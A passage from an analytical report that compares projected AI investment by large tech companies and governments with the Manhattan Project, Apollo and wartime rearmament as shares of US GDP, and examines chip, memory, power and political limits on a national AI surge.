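| Microsoft | 65 | 170 | 0.54% |
| Meta | 72 | 135–145 | 0.44% |
| **Total** | **360** | **720–740** | **2.3%** |

Each of these companies plans to spend a larger share of GDP than the Manhattan Project took in its peak year. Together they plan to spend almost three times NASA's peak share. Levin and Maas turned out to be wrong within six years about what private companies could afford.

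The total in the table roughly doubles, which slightly overstates the growth. Microsoft's 2025 figure covers the fiscal year ending in June 2025, and companies differ in how they count leased equipment. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. If the full-year total grew at the same rate, it rose by about one percentage point of GDP in 2026.

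These totals overstate American AI investment because they include data centers in other countries, ordinary cloud computing and, for Amazon, warehouses. About a third of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter went to businesses other than its cloud division.

*The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) gives a narrower estimate, putting AI-related investment inside the United States at about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI calculated this from data center construction, networking equipment, and the amount by which business spending on computers exceeded its earlier trend. The method could count some ordinary computer purchases as AI investment, but the resulting figure is the better one to compare with a national program.

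The four companies spent about $133 billion in that quarter, an annual rate of 1.7% of GDP, so the narrower measure was about half of their spending. If that ratio held for the year, AI investment in the United States would be about 1.1% of GDP in 2026, still well above the peak share for either the Manhattan Project or NASA.

AI spending has also risen faster as a share of GDP than spending on the Manhattan Project or Apollo did. Wachter and Wachter's five-company total was 0.8% of GDP in 2024 and is forecast to reach 2.4% in 2026, a rise of 0.8 percentage points a year. That matches the pace of Polish rearmament after 2022 and is about six times the pace of either project. On the narrower measure, AI's share has risen by about 0.3 points a year since the boom began in 2023, about twice the pace of either project.

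Private investors have financed booms of this size before. According to research cited by the White House, American railroad investment peaked at 2.6% of GDP in 1854. Wachter and Wachter put investment in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s at about 1.5%.

A single AI developer is more comparable to a government program than the four companies are together. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That is an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, or 0.13% of GDP, a third of the Manhattan Project's peak share. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year, and at that pace it would pass 0.4% of GDP in less than a year. Unlike the Manhattan Project, Anthropic spends some of this money on serving customers.

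### How long private money can keep growing

The companies expect to spend more in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four will likely spend a total of $1 trillion. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the four and Oracle will spend $1.09 trillion, or 3.4% of GDP, though none of the companies had issued formal guidance for that year.

At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not begun. Like a government's obligations, these will turn into spending over several years.

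But the four companies are running short of their own cash to invest. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the latest quarter it was negative for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Further growth will depend more on borrowing, rapidly rising AI revenue, or possibly public money.

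### What governments spend

Governments spend far less on AI than these companies do. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, or about 0.04% of GDP, most of it for drones and other vehicles. An earlier American attempt to build advanced AI, the Defense Department's Strategic Computing Initiative, cost about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993.

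In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. Congress has not funded one on that scale. The White House describes its role mainly as removing regulations, speeding up construction and promoting exports, which leaves most of the investment to companies.

If Congress funded a program at the Manhattan Project's share, $126 billion a year, it would add about 17% to what the four companies plan to spend in 2026, which is less than their own spending growth in a single year. The program could still matter a great deal if it pooled chips or paid for work that companies neglect.

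### Rearmament budgets in today's economy

The military buildups are a better guide to a surge far larger than private spending. The table below applies the rise in each case to a $31.5 trillion economy.

| Surge | Points of GDP added | Extra spending in the final year | Average increase per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4 | $0.13 trillion | $0.04 trillion |
| NASA, fiscal 1961–1966 | 0.65 | $0.20 trillion | $0.04 trillion |
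| Five technology companies, 2024–2026 | 1.6 | $0.51 trillion | $0.26 trillion |
| Korean War period, general buildup only | 5 | $1.6 trillion | $0.53 trillion |
| Korean War period, all defense | 9.1 | $2.9 trillion | $0.96 trillion |
| Second World War, fiscal 1940–1943 | 35.3 | $11.1 trillion | $3.7 trillion |

At the pace of the whole Korean War buildup, the government would add $0.96 trillion in the first year, more than the four companies plan to spend in 2026. At the Second World War pace, it would add five times the companies' planned total. A government could budget these sums, but most of the money in both buildups went to a wide range of goods and to soldiers' pay, while an AI surge would concentrate spending on a few products.

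### Chips and memory

The growth of advanced packaging capacity is one measure of how quickly chip supply can expand. Advanced packaging joins a processor to its memory, and nearly every high-end AI chip needs it. According to industry estimates collected by Epoch AI, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could package about 13,000 to 16,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Its capacity therefore grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025.

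As a rough calculation, suppose the supply of everything the four companies buy can grow 1.9-fold in a year at current prices. It would rise from the $730 billion they purchased in 2026 to about $1.39 trillion in 2027. If the companies wanted $1 trillion of that, $390 billion would be left for a government surge.

| Government's added budget | Amount | Part that available supply could meet |
|---|---|---|
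| Korean War period, general buildup only | $0.53 trillion | about 75% |
| Korean War period, all defense | $0.96 trillion | about 40% |
| Second World War | $3.7 trillion | about 10% |

The rest would raise prices, take chips from private buyers or go into unfilled orders. The calculation is crude because it uses packaging to represent buildings, power equipment and everything else, and because it ignores improvements in chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, faster than packaging capacity has grown recently. If supply kept growing at these rates, it could catch up with the smaller budgets over three or four years.

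Packaging may no longer be the tightest limit. Cortex Advisory, a research firm, cites a projection that TSMC's packaging shortfall would narrow from about 20% at the start of 2026 to 10% by the end of the year. Even a 10% shortfall would leave TSMC with no spare capacity for a sudden government order.

Memory is also scarce. AI chips use stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that the market for it was about $31.6 billion in the year to November 2025. Tom's Hardware reported in January 2026 that manufacturers were prioritizing this memory, which made ordinary memory for PCs and other devices scarcer and more expensive. Private AI spending was already taking resources from other buyers. The same report described chipmakers as cautious about adding capacity.

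The chip industry is also small compared with these budgets. Epoch AI estimates that the four main designers spent about $53 billion on components for their AI chips in 2025. The finished chips sold for much more, and servers and buildings added to the cost. A sudden $0.96 trillion of demand could therefore mostly raise profits before it produced many more chips.

### Electricity

Power would probably be a harder limit than chips over several years. Berg and Ho's project would have used roughly $800 billion of hardware and, by the corrected estimate above, needed about 18 gigawatts. With other costs included, the project would have cost about $55 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the first year of a surge at the pace of the whole Korean War buildup would require about 17 gigawatts of additional power, roughly double the gas capacity that companies planned to add in 2027.

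By the final year, $2.9 trillion of extra spending would require about 50 more gigawatts annually. Spending equivalent to that of the Second World War would require about 200, more than the generating capacity of Texas, which Berg and Ho put at 155 gigawatts.

Gas turbines are a common source of power for new data centers, and three manufacturers dominate the market for large ones. In a November 2025 report, ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, wrote that most of their order books were full for five years and that some deliveries took seven. ADNOC sells natural gas, so it benefits from strong demand, but long waits for turbines would limit any buyer. Two of the three manufacturers, GE Vernova and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, had about 70 gigawatts of orders for 2024 to 2026. One late year of the Korean-sized surge would use most of those 70 gigawatts.

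A government could speed this up by using other power sources such as solar panels with batteries, or by using the Defense Production Act to give its turbine orders priority. Berg and Ho also suggest requisitioning electricity from existing plants. Their 7.4-gigawatt project would have taken only about 2% of generating capacity in Texas or 6% in Pennsylvania. An 18-gigawatt site would take about 9% in Texas or 28% in Pennsylvania, which would be much harder to hide from other customers.

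Even the current private buildout is running into delays. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered data center capacity late, not because it lacked money.

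## Where the comparisons fail

A forecaster who converts a historical share of GDP into present-day dollars assumes that a government would want, raise and use money for AI much as earlier governments did for bombs, rockets and tanks. AI differs from those cases in several ways. Some differences affect how large a share of GDP the effort could take, and others affect how soon the money could produce working systems.

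| Difference from the historical cases | Mainly affects | Makes the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| AI earns revenue | Scale | Too low |
| The prize may be larger | Scale | Too low |
| AI could raise national output | Scale and speed | Too low |
| Little idle capacity | Speed | Too high |
| Few chip suppliers, dependence on Taiwan | Speed | Too high |
| Scarce power equipment | Speed | Too high |
| No wartime consent to taxes and controls | Scale and speed | Too high |

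### Reasons the benchmarks may be too low

The Manhattan Project and Apollo had no private investors or paying customers, so the government paid their whole cost. AI companies, by contrast, can sell what they build. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) puts revenue growth in 2025 at 200% to 300% for OpenAI and about 800% for Anthropic, which then tripled its revenue in one quarter of 2026. Most of the money for the AI boom has come from private investors, according to TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026).

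Historical shares are therefore useless as limits on total AI spending. They may still help to estimate how much a state would add to private spending, because AI's revenue gives legislators a reason not to pay. Congress doesn't have to fund a data center if Microsoft expects its customers to cover the cost. Private money is less dependable in one respect, because investors can stop as soon as expected profits fall, whereas the Army paid for the bomb for three years without anything to sell.

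AI may also be worth more to a state than a bomb or a Moon landing. Levin and Maas point out that the United States planned to spend about $16 billion a year on the F-35, which only improves on earlier fighters, while AGI might transform many kinds of warfare at once. But the value of the earlier programs' goals didn't determine what they cost. Groves could get more money for the Manhattan Project when he needed it, so 0.4% of GDP was what his plants cost, and Roosevelt might have paid several times as much. AI spending has no obvious point at which a government would have enough. Developers have kept building better systems by using more computing power, so a government that valued AI very highly could keep finding uses for money.

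Budgets depend on how valuable officials think a project is, and officials can be wrong. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that better intelligence about Germany in 1942 could have reduced the need for the Manhattan Project. A mistaken belief that the race was close was enough to justify the spending. By the same logic, officials who underestimate AI will spend little on it, however valuable it actually is.

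The last reason is that AI could enlarge the economy that pays for it. Davidson's model includes this effect, since AI gradually takes over the research that improves AI. Over a typical surge, though, the gain in funding would be modest. If AI raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, GDP after three years would be about 25% larger than otherwise. A program at 0.4% of that larger GDP would have as much money as one at 0.5% of the smaller GDP. This change is small compared with the gap between the Manhattan Project's share of GDP and the nine percentage points that the Korean War buildup added.

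AI might help more by speeding up research and construction directly. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) finds that the effect in any field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the rest. If a new chip takes ten months to design and ten months to manufacture and test, an AI that designed it instantly would cut the total from twenty months to ten, and a better AI designer would save no more time. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* goes further, quoting the economist Matt Clancy's view that partial automation produces no lasting acceleration. Even a one-time halving of the time to a new chip would still matter a great deal to a government in a hurry.

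### Reasons they may be too high

The United States began rearming in 1940 with millions of people out of work, and no rich country has that much slack today. This difference is a good reason to distrust the Second World War as a guide to speed. The objection is much weaker for the Korean War buildup, which began with 5% unemployment. A program the size of the Manhattan Project would need less than half a percent of national output, so general unemployment would hardly affect it. It would depend on spare capacity in a few industries, which are already very busy.

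Advanced chips are the clearest case. A few companies design them, and most are made in Taiwan, which China claims. Berg and Ho warn that a war over Taiwan would make it harder for Nvidia to supply a national project, though it might also make the government more eager to have one. So the crisis most likely to persuade Congress to spend could also sharply reduce what the money would buy. The United States faced a similar problem in 1942, when it lost its main sources of natural rubber to Japan and had to build a synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing. A government cut off from Taiwan would still have the chips already in American data centers. Berg and Ho estimate that putting those chips under one organization would by itself bring the largest training run forward by about a year.

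Power equipment is scarce because data centers and other customers have already ordered so much of it. In July 2026, the turbine maker GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). By September, new gas turbine orders faced delivery in 2032, and *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power* (Robb, 2026) described developers switching to other equipment. The shortage may last, since Siemens Energy thinks high demand could continue through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

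Substitutes such as boilers can ease this shortage, and so can priority orders. Berg and Ho note that much of the new gas capacity planned for 2027 was going to data centers anyway. Most advanced AI chips are also going to data centers anyway. Supply limits therefore matter most if the state tries to build its own data centers in addition to those companies are building. If it takes over or directs existing projects, it can quickly have a very large program without many new factories, but total AI computing will grow much less than the government's budget suggests.

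Some steps will still take time even with priority. Berg and Ho cite earlier Epoch AI research, based on past projects, which found that a power plant of more than 3 gigawatts takes around five years to build. Developers can build the data centers themselves much faster. xAI built its first Colossus data center in just over four months, when 16 months would normally have been impressive.

Wartime governments could raise taxes, ration goods and direct factories because most people accepted the need. Peacetime governments have less freedom. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, written by Martin and Halina around 2019, mentions the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator that Congress canceled in 1993 after its cost had risen to $12 billion.

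A government needs more public consent the more it wants to spend. NASA's spending reached 0.8% of GDP without rationing or price controls, and a government could borrow a similar sum for AI. A surge like the whole Korean War buildup would require $2.9 trillion a year by its final year. Congress would then need to raise taxes, cut other programs or borrow so much that nearly all voters would notice. The objection about consent is therefore strong against the rearmament benchmarks but weak against the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

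Control over companies is a separate legal problem that affects speed more than scale. The main American law here, the Defense Production Act, mostly makes companies fill government orders before any others, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Officials use it often, and Berg and Ho count over 100 uses during the COVID-19 pandemic. Merging the leading laboratories would go much further. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) concludes that a literal reading of the act seems to allow a merger, but that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Truman lost such a dispute in 1952 over his seizure of the steel mills. A president who wanted to move fast would be wise to get a new law first, but passing one would take time unless Congress was also alarmed.

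### Whether AI is ready for a sprint

Even plentiful money, chips and power might not bring advanced AI much sooner. In their argument about readiness, Levin and Maas describe a problem as having a "surface area", which measures how many people can usefully work on it at once. When the surface area is small, progress depends on a few researchers making discoveries one after another, and hiring thousands more doesn't help. More money speeds up the work once the problem has divided into tasks that separate teams can do at the same time. Nuclear physics had a small surface area in 1932. Ten years later, the Army could give uranium separation to one group of companies and plutonium production to another.

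Levin and Maas call the period after this change a "runway". A sprint down it would shorten a decade or more of work to about three and a half years, as in the Manhattan Project, or at most eight, as in Apollo. In 2020 they considered three possibilities:

- AI had not reached the runway but eventually would. They thought this most likely.
- AI was already on the runway, because researchers only had to make existing kinds of systems much larger.
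- There would be no runway, because the last step toward AGI would be a single discovery that cost almost nothing to use.

Levin and Maas concluded in 2020 that the runway had not begun, mainly because of how companies and governments were behaving. No AI laboratory had an annual budget of several billion dollars, although five technology companies each spent more than $10 billion a year on research and development. Levin and Maas reasoned that those companies would have invested far more if anyone could have made a convincing case that AGI was within reach. Four companies now plan to spend over $700 billion in a year, mostly on data centers. By Levin and Maas's test, many investors seem to think the runway has begun. But spending is harder to interpret now than it was in 2020, because companies would build many of these data centers to serve customers even if AGI still required a major discovery.

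Martin and Halina were more doubtful that money could buy AGI. They wrote that the Manhattan Project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, while nobody understood the principles of intelligence. This objection has since weakened, because developers have made AI far more capable without a settled theory of intelligence, largely by applying more computing power and data to known methods. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes the current race as relying on known mathematics and model designs, with innovation in how developers refine them.

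Much of the present work can also be split among separate teams, which can build data centers, collect training data and test hundreds of small changes to a model at the same time. But some steps have to be done in order. Before a very large training run, developers carry out smaller runs to find problems, and each depends on the results of the last. Berg and Ho suggest that this may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected.

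A government could pay for rival methods in parallel, as the Manhattan Project did. But several very large training runs at once would each get fewer chips, so the government would have to accept smaller runs to reduce the risk that every method fails.

AI probably passes the readiness test for building larger and better systems of the current kind. Whether it passes the test for building AGI depends on whether such systems can become AGI, and partly on what counts as AGI. Martin and Halina point out that everyone on the Manhattan Project knew after the first bomb test that they had succeeded. AI researchers, by contrast, don't agree on how they would recognize AGI.

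Even if AI is ready, a government can add less relative to existing projects than it could have in 2020, because companies are already spending heavily. Levin and Maas loosely defined a sprint as a project with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing ones. Anthropic alone is spending on computing at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, so a project 10 to 100 times as large would cost about $400 billion to $4 trillion a year, or 1.3% to 13% of GDP. A project with the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would get $126 billion a year, only about three times Anthropic's spending. A sprint in the original sense would need a budget closer to that of wartime rearmament, unless the government pooled the companies' chips.

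### Surges that stayed small

Forecasters who start from famous successes also overestimate how much alarmed governments usually spend. Davis (2026), in *Ten Lessons for Industrial Policy and One Chart*, complains of a similar bias in writing about government support for industry. He guesses that there are hundreds of articles about its successes in East Asia for every one about its failure in Puerto Rico.

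Federal energy research after the 1973 oil embargo is the best-documented surge that stayed small. Despite Carter's talk of the "moral equivalent of war", it never took more than about 0.1% of GDP in a year. Spending from 1974 to 2008 totaled $118 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is almost as much as the Manhattan Project and the direct costs of Apollo combined, but spread over 35 years. Most energy programs shrank steadily during the 1980s as oil became cheaper.

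The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress created in 1980, shows how quickly the reason for a program can disappear. It was supposed to finance large plants that private companies considered too risky, which would turn coal and other materials into substitutes for oil. These plants made commercial sense only while oil was expensive. The corporation closed in 1986 after oil prices fell. The Service also blames environmental problems, poor management and a lack of support from the Reagan administration.

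The United States also attempted an AI surge in 1983, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Strategic Computing Initiative. It cost only about 0.002% of GDP a year. Levin and Maas write that it aimed at what people would now call AGI, with a very primitive understanding of what that would require. In their terms, DARPA wrongly thought it was already on the runway. The budget was too small to show much about what a large program would have achieved, but it does show that military interest in AI doesn't always lead to much funding. Levin and Maas add that even if nine sprints out of ten are premature, the tenth could still matter enormously.

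Including weak responses like these can change a forecast considerably. Suppose that one alarm in four leads a government to spend 0.4% of GDP and the other three lead to 0.1%. A forecaster who knows only the first case will expect 0.4%, but the average is 0.175%. This correction matters for predicting what governments will do, but much less for estimating how much a government could spend once its leaders are convinced, because in most of the weak cases the leaders were not convinced.

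The Congressional Research Service compares the energy programs with the Manhattan Project and Apollo by asking how threatened people felt, how clear the goal was, and who would use the technology. The first three rows below follow its report, and the last applies the same questions to AI.

| Program | Threat | Goal | Main customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A German bomb, during a world war | Build an atomic bomb | Government |
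| Apollo | Soviet leadership in space | Land astronauts on the Moon and return them | Government |
| Energy research | High prices and insecure oil, mainly economic | Several, sometimes in conflict | Private buyers |
| AI | Chinese leadership in AI, partly military | No agreed definition of success | Mostly private buyers |

Threat is the factor on which AI most resembles the successful programs. American officials often compare AI to nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. But no single event has yet alarmed the American public about AI as Sputnik did about space.

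AI's goals look more like those of energy programs. Davis thinks that successful programs usually have aims that voters can easily check, and that governments are slow to notice failure when the aim is vague, like "beat China". A government could avoid this problem by choosing a narrower target, such as a training run of a certain size by a certain date.

AI also resembles energy in its customers, except that private buyers already pay for AI, whereas synthetic fuel plants needed government help because private buyers wouldn't pay enough for the fuel. Failing this test is therefore a reason to expect less public spending on AI, but not less AI overall.

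The Genesis Mission, a federal program that began in November 2025, is an early test of these comparisons. The executive order that created it called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", as CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* reports. It aims to use AI to double the country's scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, but few voters could check whether it had done so.

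The White House requested $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal year 2027, and both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft included about $468 million for work related to the Genesis Mission. In *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, Wilkinson (2026) quotes the mission's director, Darío Gil, as saying that it is "limited by funding". The Senate figure is about 0.0015% of GDP, slightly less than Strategic Computing's share. The Manhattan Project's share was about 270 times as large as the Senate figure's.

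These figures leave out more than $5 billion that around 15 federal agencies have committed and $2.5 billion in computing and other help from companies. Even if all of that counted as one year's spending, it would be only about 0.02% of GDP. The mission is also a science program, not a race to AGI, so Congress might fund a military project more generously. But it shows that a government can compare a program to the Manhattan Project without funding it on that scale.

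### One weapon or a general input

The forecast most at odds with this record comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *The Project*, a June 2024 essay in his series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and that Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He expected AI to become a decisive military technology, and argued that private companies could not protect it from Chinese spies or safely decide how to use it. He thought the government could pursue the project without owning the laboratories, by hiring them as it hires Boeing and Lockheed Martin or by forming a joint venture with them.

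Aschenbrenner's main precedent for a sudden change was the pandemic. In late February 2020 few American officials took the virus seriously, and within weeks Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. This is good evidence that Congress can act quickly without a war, but weaker evidence that data centers could be built quickly, since most of the relief went out as payments to people and businesses.

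In *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, the economist Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) accepts most of Aschenbrenner's assumptions about AI progress but not his conclusion. He argues that the same reasoning would have predicted a Manhattan Project for electricity, which is also powerful and essential to every modern military. For electricity, as for steel, computing and the internet, private companies did most of the production, and the government was one customer among many.

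Tabarrok thinks nuclear weapons are unusual because the government controls so much of their production. A stealth bomber needs jet engines and electricity, but the Air Force only has to keep secret the last few steps, which turn ordinary inputs into a weapon. If AI is also a general input, the military can buy it on the open market and keep only its own applications secret. Martin and Halina had similarly compared AI to the electrical grid, which began in the private sector and grew piece by piece.

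The dispute depends largely on what a thief would gain by stealing an AI model. Someone who steals electricity can't build a bomber with it, but Aschenbrenner expects a stolen model to be useful immediately, because it would be a complete copy of the most powerful system in the world. Tabarrok's argument was stronger when he wrote, because models then needed a lot of extra software and information to do useful work. They can now carry out long tasks with much less help. But an attacker would still need many chips to run a stolen model on a large scale, and a government could protect the models without buying the whole industry.

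Writers on AI policy still divide along these lines. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction, while the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats it as the latest information technology to prompt calls for state control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* considers a fully state-run project very unlikely because of its cost, legal obstacles and the government's lack of capacity. It favors a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies, whose contributions could raise the budget above what a share of American GDP implies.

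Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2028, and private spending has grown enormously since he wrote it. The public part of the forecast looks much less likely. Even $1 trillion a year would be about 3% of GDP, or roughly 2,000 times the Senate's draft budget for the Genesis Mission.

Even if Tabarrok is right about what AI is, governments could still spend heavily on it. Aluminum and synthetic rubber were general inputs with many civilian uses, but the American government paid for plants to make them during the Second World War because it needed far more than private companies were willing to supply. His argument therefore counts against the Manhattan Project as a model for AI, but much less against wartime mobilization.
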